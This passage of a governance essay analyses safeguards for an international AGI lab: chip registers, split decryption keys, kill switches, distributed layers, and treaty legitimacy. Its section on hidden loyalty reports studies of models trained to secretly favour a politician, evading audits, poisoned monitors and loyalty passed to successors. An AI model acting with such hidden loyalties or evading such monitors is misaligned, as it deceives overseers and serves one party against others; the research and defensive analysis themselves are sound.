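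The case for starting a register of AI chips early is stronger. A register begun now would have to reconstruct the history of about 20 million H100-equivalents. One begun in 2029 would have to cover 200 million, if the AI Futures Project's projection is right. Governments could keep such a register without agreeing on anything else about AI.

### The estimates that matter most

The number of chips inspectors could miss has the largest effect on whether a lab could meet the timing condition for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Across Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone, the run takes 18 to 100 days. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to base on other crimes. The investigations into Megaspeed and Supermicro could provide a rate for chip smuggling itself. McGuire wants investigators to establish exactly how many chips went to each data centre in South-East Asia.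 If they published the totals, researchers could compare them with the numbers the press and the courts had already found. A rate near 80% would suggest that outsiders notice most large diversions, but a treaty could not rely on them if the rate were near 10%.

The pace of algorithmic progress matters more over a longer period. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hidden run would still need about 32,000 chips and 45 MW after two years, which inspectors might hope to find. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the run would need 2,900 chips, and inspectors would depend almost entirely on informants. Researchers could also train a model of at least 100 billion weights across several dozen sites and report how much slower it was than training in one building. A large slowdown would mean a longer breakout time for a scattered programme, while a small one would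 confirm that searching for large buildings is of little use.

Detection time is the hardest quantity to estimate through desk research, but allied governments could measure it. One government would secretly fit out a data centre of about 5 MW, under rules that kept its purchases and power supply realistic. The others would know only that it was somewhere in that country and would search for it with their usual sources. They would record the day they first suspected the right building and the day they could have convinced a sceptical third government. The gap between those dates may be the longest part of the process, as it has been with Megaspeed.

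## Keeping the host state from taking over the lab

The government hosting the lab's computers has a breakout time close to zero. The finished model is already running in buildings that the government's police can enter, so the government would not need a secret programme to build one.

Suppose Forethought's exclusive lab has trained a system that would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over every other state. Half of the lab's computing is in the United States, as the draft treaty provides. Federal agents could take over the American data centres, send the foreign staff home and tell the engineers to keep working. A legal order might achieve the same result. The lab would hire a company such as OpenAI to build its AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the American government make companies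 accept national defence contracts, though people disagree about how far this power extends.

The other eight founders cannot outvote the United States, which holds 52% of the votes. They could stop supplying equipment for making chips, but that would take months to have an effect. On the day of a takeover, they would have only the safeguards that engineers had already built into the lab. Forethought proposes dividing the data centres, giving every founder a kill switch, and encrypting the weights so that no founder can unlock them alone.

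### Data centres in several countries

If the host seizes half of the lab's chips, a training run that would have taken 100 days with all of them takes 200. If the nine founders each held an equal share of the chips, a host with only its own share would need 900 days. Forethought nevertheless wants half the computing in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and partly because this would make the project more attractive to Americans. The draft would even allow the other half to be in a single country.

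Spreading the chips does much less to protect a model that already exists. The host needs only one copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, and American companies own plenty of chips outside the lab. Training across borders can increase the risk, because with a method like DiLoCo every site holds a complete copy of the model, and any founder with a data centre could seize one.

The main benefit of giving the other founders a copy of the system and half the chips is that the host would not gain a monopoly by seizing the lab. The other founders could keep using and improving the system, which makes a seizure less tempting. But a seizure would still restart the race that the lab was supposed to end, and the company's engineers would probably be mostly on the American side.

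### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and distributing parts among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that two-thirds of them (six out of nine) must agree to unlock the model. A footnoted version of the proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

The lab would encrypt the weights with a key, which is a long random number, and split the key among its members. In the simplest case, any two of three members can recover it. If the key were 7, the lab could draw a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The three members would receive the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them could redraw the line and follow it back to 7. One member alone would learn nothing about the key, because a line through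 a single point can start at any height.

For six out of nine, the lab uses a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Each of the nine founders receives one point, from f(1) to f(9). Six points are enough to solve for the six unknowns, but five leave every possible key equally likely. To make this exact, the calculation keeps only remainders after division by a large prime number. The United States would need five other founders to unlock a stored copy. If the four that already share intelligence with it agreed, they would together hold five shares, only one short of the six needed.

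Splitting the key protects backups and stolen drives but not a running model, because the chips need a readable copy of the weights in memory while the lab is training or serving users. The agents in the example can leave the machines on and use the model where it is. They can also copy its two terabytes to other computers in less than three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

A split decryption key and a kill switch that cuts the power are much stronger together than apart. Chips lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off, so if the drives hold only encrypted copies, nobody can restart the model without six founders' parts of the key. This works only if the power goes off before anyone makes a readable copy.

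### Protecting a model while it runs

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, called Confidential Computing impractical for frontier AI because a production-size model did not fit into the protected part of a chip. A larger protected area would solve this, but the host could still physically attack the chips. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial features and ones that could withstand a state with physical access.

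Cryptography can also let several parties compute with weights that none of them sees, but it is still extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, describes a test in which three parties ran a model with 7 billion weights and needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 500-word answer would take more than two days. The test also assumed that all three parties followed the agreed procedure, and a host government that had just sent police into the lab would not follow it.

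A faster approach is to divide the running model among several sites. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so each site can hold some of them and pass its results on. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) adds a defence against anyone who collects the pieces one at a time. Every 30 seconds or so, neighbouring sites change their weights by a random transformation and its inverse. The two changes cancel out while the sites work together, but pieces taken at different times don't fit together. On models of up to about a billion weights, this added 3% to response times. An attacker who tried to join mismatched pieces needed at least 60% as much training data as training from scratch would require.

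The design assumes that an attacker controls few of the machines. If p is the attacker's share, R the number of copies of each piece, S the number of pieces and T the number of transformations, the chance of extracting the model is roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S.

If the host has a thousandth of the machines and there are ten copies of each of 30 pieces, 3pR is 0.03 and the chance that the host holds at least one copy of every piece at the same moment is negligible. If the host has half the machines, 3pR is 15, which is far outside the range where the formula applies, and the host would probably hold a complete set at some moment.

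The lab could solve this by never placing certain layers in the United States. The American data centres would then depend on sites in, say, Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan to finish every calculation. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the Pacific through optical fibre, so a round trip for each token would limit a conversation through Japan to about 12 tokens a second. That is tolerable, and Canada is much closer. If the three countries refused to cooperate after a seizure, the model would stop working in the United States. The host would have to rebuild the missing layers, and nobody knows how much training that takes when the rest of the model is intact.

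### Who can press the switch

*Taking control* (2023), which set out the plan for MAGIC, already included a kill switch for AI emergencies. The staff could operate it, since they and the local police would presumably both want to stop a dangerous system. Forethought's switches have to work even when the people who control the building resist. The simplest switch cuts the mains and the backup generators, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw. But federal agents could guard the circuit breakers or reconnect the power.

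A remote "off" signal has a similar weakness, because it can't reliably reach chips that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of small security blocks on the chip each send out a random number, which the founders sign digitally and return. Each signature adds to the block's allowance, and every operation uses some of it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the circuit it controls. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

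Petrie suggests that each permission should last for days, so that a network failure does not stop the lab. The host would then have days to make a copy, which takes only three minutes, and the copy would run on any ordinary chip. The design is also meant mainly to withstand a clandestine project with a billion-dollar budget. Petrie treats a state as a harder case, partly because states may help design and manufacture the chips. According to Ansari, chip off-switches still need research and development, and there is no prototype of a system that requires several governments to approve a training run.

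Even if the chips worked perfectly, the founders would have to decide how many of them must agree to shut down the lab. Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could do so alone. If one could, the United States could seize its own half of the lab while switching off the other half. Any other founder could threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute, and a hacker would need to break into only one government to shut the lab down.

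A rough calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that each of the nine founders has a 2% chance per year of triggering its switch through error, hacking or malice, and that after a real seizure, each of the eight founders other than the host has a 50% chance of deciding in time.

| Founders who must agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real seizure |
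|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 6 | Practically zero | 14% |

Two or three looks far better than one or six. The figures assume that governments act independently, but they would telephone each other, rely on the same intelligence and face the same threats from Washington. If all eight hesitated together, the chance of success would be much lower than in the table.

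Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study similar problems in chips that need regular approval from several governments. If every government must approve, any one of them can demand concessions by threatening to refuse. A government that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could also refuse in order to disable everyone else's. Their simplest remedy is to let any one major state renew the permission, so that chips stop only if all the states withhold it. This prevents blackmail but would not restrain a host state, which would renew its own permission. The rule would therefore have to exclude the host's approval, such as American approval for chips on American soil.

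Forethought doubts that the United States would accept kill switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other founders keep their chips in their own countries, destroying them would increase the American share of the remaining chips. The milder version helps only if the other founders own chips inside the American data centres, and even then the United States would still have its own chips.

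A better arrangement would require more founders to agree to destruction than to a brief pause. Two founders could pause a site for three days, but six would have to agree to extend the pause or destroy anything. An accident would then lose only days of work, and blackmailers could threaten less damage. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that fall back to a limited set of permitted uses when approval lapses, which would make a mistaken pause even less disruptive. A pause would not protect weights that the host had already copied.

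### Loyalty hidden in the model

A host that fears these safeguards could take over more quietly by shaping the model to serve its interests. Under Forethought's draft, the lab's rules would bar the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Members would also need to know whether the model follows those rules. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that xAI called the behaviour unintended.

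In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small models, with up to 32 billion weights, to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme actions that would help that politician, but only if the users already held suitable extreme views. In test conversations with these users, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time, and it almost never appeared for a different politician.

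Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing with five standard techniques, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew which politician to ask about, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10–17% of responses. In models whose training mixed the loyal examples with far more ordinary conversation, the figure was 3% or less. Each percentage came from only 30 responses, so the figures are imprecise, but the results clearly show that a model can pass an ordinary interview and still be loyal to someone.

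A joint lab would have the advantage of knowing whom to suspect. Its auditors could test 30 candidates, such as the founding governments, their leaders and the company's executives, with 100 possible triggers each. A frontier lab could afford this, though Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search too expensive. Twenty conversations of 10,000 tokens for each combination come to 600 million tokens. At two operations per weight per token, a model with a trillion weights would need 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a millionth of a training run at Forethought's threshold. Guessing the right trigger would be much harder.

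Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 conversations from the data were. When one conversation in eight was training material meant to make the model loyal, five of the seven with the highest rating came from that material. When the share was one in 32, one of the three with the highest rating did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. The most useful right members could demand is therefore access to all the training data, including whatever the company adds in the final stages.

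A capable host could defeat this check too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which models picked up traits from data that looked harmless. It also reports that 32 tampered examples were enough to plant a weakness in an AI monitor. Each founder should therefore bring its own monitor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which a secretly loyal model helps train its successors and passes the loyalty on, so the checks would have to be repeated for each new model.

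Examining the weights directly may be more reliable. Simple tests of a model's internal activity have detected some other kinds of planted behaviour, but Lamerton and Roger did not try them on loyalties. Using these tests in a joint lab would mean giving foreign auditors access to the running model.

### Missing copies and suppressed warnings

Members would also want to know that no copy of the weights has left the lab. They cannot establish this afterwards, because copying leaves the original unchanged and they would have no way to see a drive in a government safe. They would need unbroken records and guards from several countries at every exit. A cap on outgoing traffic would help at sites that serve no users. At 10 megabits per second, sending out two terabytes takes 18 days, which leaves time to notice the transfer.

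A third check is whether the lab reports dangerous findings honestly. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, grows by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's policy used a factor of two and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. If effective compute grew tenfold, OpenAI's factor would trigger three reports and Google DeepMind's only one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could dissent anonymously through a representative. A board of technical experts could refuse permission to train a new model. Internal auditors would examine how the project handled its risks, and a separate team would estimate the size of those risks. The project would also plan how to respond if its weights were stolen or insiders tried to seize power.

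Hastings-Woodhouse designed these features for a project run by the American government alone, and a joint lab could not copy them unchanged. The board would get its powers from Congress, whistleblowers would rely on American law, and the reports would go to the American executive. All three belong to the state that the other members need to check. The recommended model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It has the same flaw, because only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send a message on to its recipients, according to a 1979 description.

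In a joint lab, warnings should go automatically to every founder at once. Dissenters should be able to choose a representative from another country and claim asylum there, and the auditors for each site should come from states other than its host. These measures would still fall short of the most demanding audits researchers have described, which include surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Ansari cites a judgment that such audits are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

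### More members, more ways to leak

Nearly every check on the host gives more people access to the lab. If each member had a 3% chance per year of letting a spy reach the weights, a project with nine members would have a 24% chance per year. A state that had accepted none of the lab's rules could then obtain the system through a leak.

This is a good argument against giving every founder a complete copy. It is a much weaker argument against splitting the key, because a spy would have to steal shares from six governments. Inspectors can also examine training data or guard an exit without taking the weights home. Founders could keep much of their power to check one another if they shared permissions widely but kept readable copies to a minimum.

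Ideas are harder to divide. Brundage suggests limiting how many of the lab's technical secrets any one person learns, so that a leaker or defector can take only some of them. But Brundage also wants staff to be able to expose any false claim by the lab's leaders, and people who each know only a small part of the project may not recognise a lie about the whole. Brundage accepts that dividing knowledge too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the lab.

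The lab also needs its host for protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without a government's help. Brundage suggests that the NSA might test the American sites, but the host's intelligence service would then know the sites' weaknesses best. British or Japanese specialists could test them instead, but the United States would then have to let foreign agencies learn how to break in.

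### Tests before anyone builds the lab

Engineers could rehearse a seizure with a large model whose weights are already public. One team would play the host and take over a working data centre at a time of its choosing. A second team, spread over several capitals, would try to stop it with split keys and a power cut. The organisers would record when the host first had a readable copy of the model on another machine and when the second team acted. The second team should be made up of real officials, because government decisions may cause more of the delay than the equipment does.

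Long and colleagues' method needs testing on a model at least a hundred times larger than theirs, against an attacker who holds half the machines and every layer except a block kept abroad. The researchers would measure how much training the attacker needs to replace the block. If it takes most of a full training run, keeping layers abroad would protect the lab better than any kill switch. If it takes 1% of a run, the host could replace the block within days.

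The existing design of Petrie's security blocks has not faced an attack by a state, so chipmakers would have to build sample chips and give them to laboratories with the tools of a state. To test whether auditors can detect hidden loyalties, several teams could train large models, some of them loyal to one of the founders, and give the auditors full access to the weights and training data. The auditors would need to find the loyal models without accusing many honest ones, because a false accusation could lead a founder to press the switch.

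## Whether the lab could have authority over non-members

Split keys and kill switches would protect the founders of an exclusive lab from its host, but not countries outside it. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9% of the world's population, and their lab would decide how much computation everyone else may use to train a model. Countries that never agreed to this will want a reason to obey.

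A lawyer would ask whether the lab's rule binds a non-member country, a philosopher whether the lab has the right to make it, and a diplomat mostly whether governments and their publics believe that it has. The answers can differ, because a rule can have legal force without wide acceptance, or the reverse.

### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. The closest existing parallel to an exclusive lab is probably the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. India never signed it, so its 1998 nuclear tests did not breach the treaty, although other governments objected strongly.

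The global moratorium in the MAGIC proposal would legally bind only its signatories. Forethought's draft is more careful because it places no legal duty on non-members. If India trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without asking permission, it would lose its good standing but would not break any law.

A treaty rule can also come to bind non-members as customary law if enough states follow it and regard it as law. This usually takes years of consistent practice, and a state that objects from the start can generally claim an exemption. The states most likely to object are those that could build a rival lab, so custom would mainly bind states that would not have built one anyway.

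### A right to rule

The philosopher's question is about normative legitimacy, and the diplomat's is about sociological legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines ruling to include attaching disadvantages to disobedience or benefits to obedience. By this definition, Forethought's lab would rule non-members even though it would place no legal duty on them.

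To have authority, the lab must also give non-members a reason to follow rules they disagree with. Someone who joins a club has a reason to follow its rules, including the ones that seem silly. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason. An exclusive lab would need non-members to have one because its threshold will change. Brazil might agree today that 10^27 FLOP is a sensible limit. If the lab had authority, Brazil would also have a reason to respect a limit of 10^26 next year, even if Brazilian scientists thought it too strict.

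Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of governments is not enough to create such authority. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give those governments a veto. Weak states may also have no real choice but to consent, as when they join the World Trade Organization because staying out would harm them so much. A country that accepted the lab's rule in writing to avoid losing AI trade would satisfy Article 35, but its acceptance would be weak evidence that the lab had the right to make the rule. A world democracy in which everyone had an equal say might give the lab that right, but no existing institution could run one.

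Buchanan and Keohane propose an intermediate standard with three parts. The first is the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, though a few may stay out without making an institution illegitimate. The founding countries in Forethought's proposal are all democracies, but they do not include India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa or France, and India alone has nearly twice the founders' combined population.

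Second, an institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits at least as great as any feasible alternative would, and must do what it claims to do. Forethought's draft has members promise not to use AI to persecute people in their own countries, which helps with the human rights requirement. The lab's stated aim is to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity", so outsiders could fairly object if the gains were divided very unequally.

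The third part is the hardest for an exclusive lab, which exists partly to keep secrets. Outsiders must be able to find out how the institution performs, and to challenge both its decisions and its choice of whom to answer to. The World Bank, for example, has long answered for its conduct, but mainly to its largest donors. Buchanan and Keohane accept that good reasons can override openness. The lab has good reasons to hide its weights and training methods, but much weaker ones to hide why it lowered the threshold or how its members voted on a country's standing. It could publish drafts of such decisions and answer objections before making them final, as many national regulators do.

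### The argument against an exclusive club

Critics of an exclusive lab could put their case like this:

1. The lab's decisions impose grave risks and losses on everyone.
2. An institution that does this owes those people a say, or a justification they could accept.
3. Non-members of an exclusive lab have neither.
4. Therefore the lab may not forbid them to build advanced AI.

Forethought argues in one note that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Every country is at risk if the lab builds something it cannot control, but the ban hurts only countries that could otherwise have trained such a model. At two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s costs about $1.4 billion. India and France could afford that. For Estonia it would be about 3% of a year's economic output, so Estonia would lose little from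 the ban but as much as anyone from an accident. A share of the profits might compensate India, while Estonia has more reason to want a say in safety.

Requiring an institution to give a vote to everyone it affects would be too demanding. American interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, but few people think Kenya should help set them, and Buchanan and Keohane do not require everyone affected to take part either. But the lab would go further than a central bank, because it would forbid outsiders to do certain things and penalise them if they did, and it would have to justify that. A ban on anyone training such models until someone can show they are safe would be easier to justify, because it treats all countries alike. Letting only the founders train them would need a further reason, such as safety work that outsiders can inspect. India, for example, could not be expected to accept such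 a rule just because the founders got there first.

MAGIC would give non-members no say in its decisions, and the only justification it would offer them is the danger of advanced AI. Forethought's lab would be open to new members, but members with two-thirds of the votes could reject a country that was willing to pay and follow the rules. Most countries also could not afford a seat on the lab's board, which requires contributing more than 1% of the investment. If the lab raised enough for a trillion-dollar training run, a seat would cost over $10 billion, or about a fifth of Estonia's annual output.

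Even if the critics are right about all this, the founders might still be justified in stopping some outside AI programmes. A person may stop a neighbour from storing explosives next door without having any authority over the neighbour, and the founders might likewise claim to be defending themselves against a reckless AI programme. But self-defence would justify stopping only dangerous programmes, so it would not cover a large climate model. Other countries could also use this reasoning against the lab. If China did, someone other than the lab would have to judge whether the lab or the Chinese programme was more dangerous.

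### Emergency, good results and the lesser evil

Defenders of the lab could reply that there is no time to build something fairer. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution that fails part of their standard may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the fault. An intelligence explosion might well meet the first two conditions. To meet the third, the lab would need a credible end date for the emergency. The terms in Forethought's draft are interim and would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. That could be almost two decades away, and by then the founders might be so powerful that outsiders would have no leverage.

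Supporters could also defend the lab's authority by pointing to its results. If it cured diseases and prevented a catastrophe, objections to its voting rules might seem petty. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can serve people's interests without having the right to rule them. Outsiders would also have to obey the ban for years before they could judge the results. Until then, promised benefits would support the lab's claim to authority only to the extent that outsiders could check its progress.

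Forethought's own reply is that there is no better option. It calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but prefers it to "a single nation calling all of the shots". This is the most persuasive of the three replies. Kenya would be safer with nine governments checking one another than with a single president in control. But if the United States built AGI alone, no treaty would bar India or France from trying, whereas an exclusive lab would bar them. The reply therefore defends sharing American control with allies better than it defends forbidding everyone else to compete.

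The strength of this defence depends on how much control the allies would really have. The introduction to Forethought's series describes giving other countries influence over relatively few decisions and "letting the US call the shots day to day".

### What the votes would be worth

Under Forethought's plan, votes are proportional to ownership shares in the lab. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions, including who is in good standing, how to enforce the rules and whether to amend the treaty, need two-thirds.

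Companies may own equity but may not vote with it. Forethought does not work out what follows from this, but the arithmetic is short. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the American share would be

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%.

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone.

| Who holds the last 23% | Voting shares | American share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
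|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52% | No |
| Companies 20%, countries 3% | 80 | 65% | No |
| Companies only | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies only, and good-standing equity carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The last row is a real possibility. The draft makes votes proportional to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that non-members in good standing would own shares without voting. The United States might also start with more than two-thirds of the votes, because the 23% goes on sale in stages and the draft does not specify whether unsold shares count.

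Forethought's main proposal would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five others. Its treaty text omits this safeguard, and the other eight founders should insist on adding it before they sign anything. The safeguard would not help outsiders much, because the founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a major decision. They could, for example, declare India in bad standing even if every country outside the founding group voted against it.

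Outsiders' share of the profits would be small too. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing goes to each country equally, and half goes by population. Suppose that all 184 United Nations members outside the founding group qualify, and that the founders take nothing from this pool. The 184 countries have about 7.5 billion people, and India has about 1.47 billion, so India would receive

5% ÷ 184 + 5% × (1.47 ÷ 7.5) = 0.03% + 0.98% ≈ 1.0%.

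Estonia, with 1.4 million people, would receive 0.028%, nearly all of it from the half that is divided equally. If the lab paid out a trillion dollars a year, India would get $10 billion, or about $7 per person, and Estonia would get $280 million, or about $200 per person. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, but unlike India and Estonia, it would have paid for its shares.

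The pool also creates a conflict of interest, because the countries that are supposed to judge one another's conduct fairly would gain from a guilty verdict. When one country loses its good standing, the others divide its share. If China dropped out, for example, India's share would rise by more than a fifth.

### Sharing the benefits

Sharing benefits more generously is the simplest way to make the lab fairer, but a share of the profits can't compensate anyone for an accident that leaves no profits. Sharing may also persuade states to comply, but a state that complies only for the benefits will stop when someone offers more. Buchanan and Keohane expect support to last longer if it rests on moral reasons as well as self-interest.

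Non-members might value cheap access to the lab's models and the promises about sovereignty more than the dividends. The draft also offers them "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" without defining fair. The main weakness of all these promises is that the founders could withdraw them. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can normally revoke a right they have given to an outside state, unless they meant it to be irrevocable without that state's consent. The founders could write into the treaty that non-members' rights can't be revoked without their consent. They could also let an independent tribunal decide who is in good standing, instead of voting on it themselves. Neither change would cost them much money, and together they would give non-members a right to the benefits that doesn't depend on the founders' goodwill.

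### What happened at Intelsat

Intelsat, Forethought's model for the lab, began on even less equal terms. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States passed a law in 1962 to create a global satellite system with other nations, and decided within a month to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. American officials expected those countries to demand one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would stall the negotiations.

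Intelsat's first agreements, signed in 1964, gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from its partners. For some of them, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. The United States could never make an important decision alone, whereas under Forethought's plan it might be able to. Copying Intelsat's rule, which counts partners' votes separately, would prevent that.

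In return for control at the start, the United States promised to renegotiate. The new terms, in force from 1973, capped its votes at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Intelsat also took over management of the system from Comsat, an American company. The United States accepted this because it cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans were willing to wait for a better deal.

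An AGI lab might face the opposite trend, since whoever controls the first AGI may pull further ahead. Forethought recognises that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence. The founders could make the promise harder to break by fixing its terms in advance. If the American share fell from 52% to 40% on a set date and other countries bought the difference, the founders would hold 55% and need outside votes for every major decision.

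Intelsat is a weaker precedent for a ban. It discouraged its members from building separate systems but claimed no power over non-members, and the Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat shows that countries will join an unequal organisation that offers them something useful, but not that outsiders will accept such an organisation's authority to forbid them to compete.

A lab that claims no authority over non-members gives them less to object to. CERN gives each member state one vote, according to the British think tank Chatham House, and decides by simple majority. Countries outside CERN have no reason to mind how it votes, because its decisions don't stop them from building an accelerator.

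### What China and other outsiders want

China has begun to build its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in July 2026 with headquarters in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and places WAICO outside the UN system. By November, China had ratified the agreement and put the number of founding members at 38, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

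WAICO neither builds frontier models nor forbids them. It appeals to poorer countries by offering access, and China has promised 5,000 training places over five years. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. It also quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Forethought's board would have far too few seats to give every nation one.

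A report for the World Internet Conference, written largely by Chinese experts, argues for AI governance centred on the UN. It describes export controls and "technological blockades" as bids for strategic advantage that leave less room for cooperation. An American-led lab that cut other countries off from AI trade would fit that description closely, whatever its founders intended.

Governments elsewhere also want more oversight, but they have asked for something different from an exclusive lab. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as well as four of Forethought's proposed founders: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. They want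 UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. They also want countries to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Kazakhstan signed the call and also belongs to WAICO, so countries outside the great powers are not all choosing one camp over the other.

### A mandate from the United Nations

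The UN Security Council could settle the legal problem, since all UN members have agreed to carry out its binding decisions. In 2004 it required every state, including those that had signed no treaty on the subject, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution could make the lab's threshold binding on India and Brazil.

A UN Security Council resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Of the five countries with vetoes, the United States and the United Kingdom are on Forethought's list of founders, but China, France and Russia are not. Those three would presumably want a share of control over the lab in return for their support, which would make it a rather different organisation. The United States is an obstacle too. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* has no American or Chinese signature, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries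 across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

A Council resolution would also strengthen the lab's legal power more than its right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane doubt the Council's legitimacy, because the way it makes decisions may prevent it from achieving one of its main aims, stopping mass violations of human rights. The General Assembly represents every member equally, so a vote there in favour of such a rule would be good evidence of acceptance, although the Assembly can only recommend that states follow it. The founders could ask for both a Council resolution and an Assembly vote.

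### A citizens' assembly

All these schemes give governments a voice, and many governments do not represent their people. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Noema, August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes asking people directly, in three stages. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people each, to ask users what AI should and should never do. Participants would then debate the resulting draft with one another online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. The UN would be the natural convener.

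Landemore acknowledges that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and that the models summarising their answers could distort them. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme views than the average person. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, is more doubtful, arguing that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

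An exclusive lab would add a conflict of interest. The company running the consultation might also be the one the lab had hired to build AGI, in which case it would be summarising people's opinions about its own work. The UN or a university should hold the original answers so that others can check the summaries.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments invoke and are sometimes embarrassed to ignore. Such influence takes decades to build, but the lab might make its most important decisions in its first few years. The founders could give an assembly some power sooner, for example by letting it delay a change to the threshold for 60 days until the lab had answered its objections in public. An assembly could do much of what Buchanan and Keohane ask of outside critics, but it would be a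 poor substitute for the consent of India's government, which controls whatever chips India has.

### Finding out whether outsiders accept the lab

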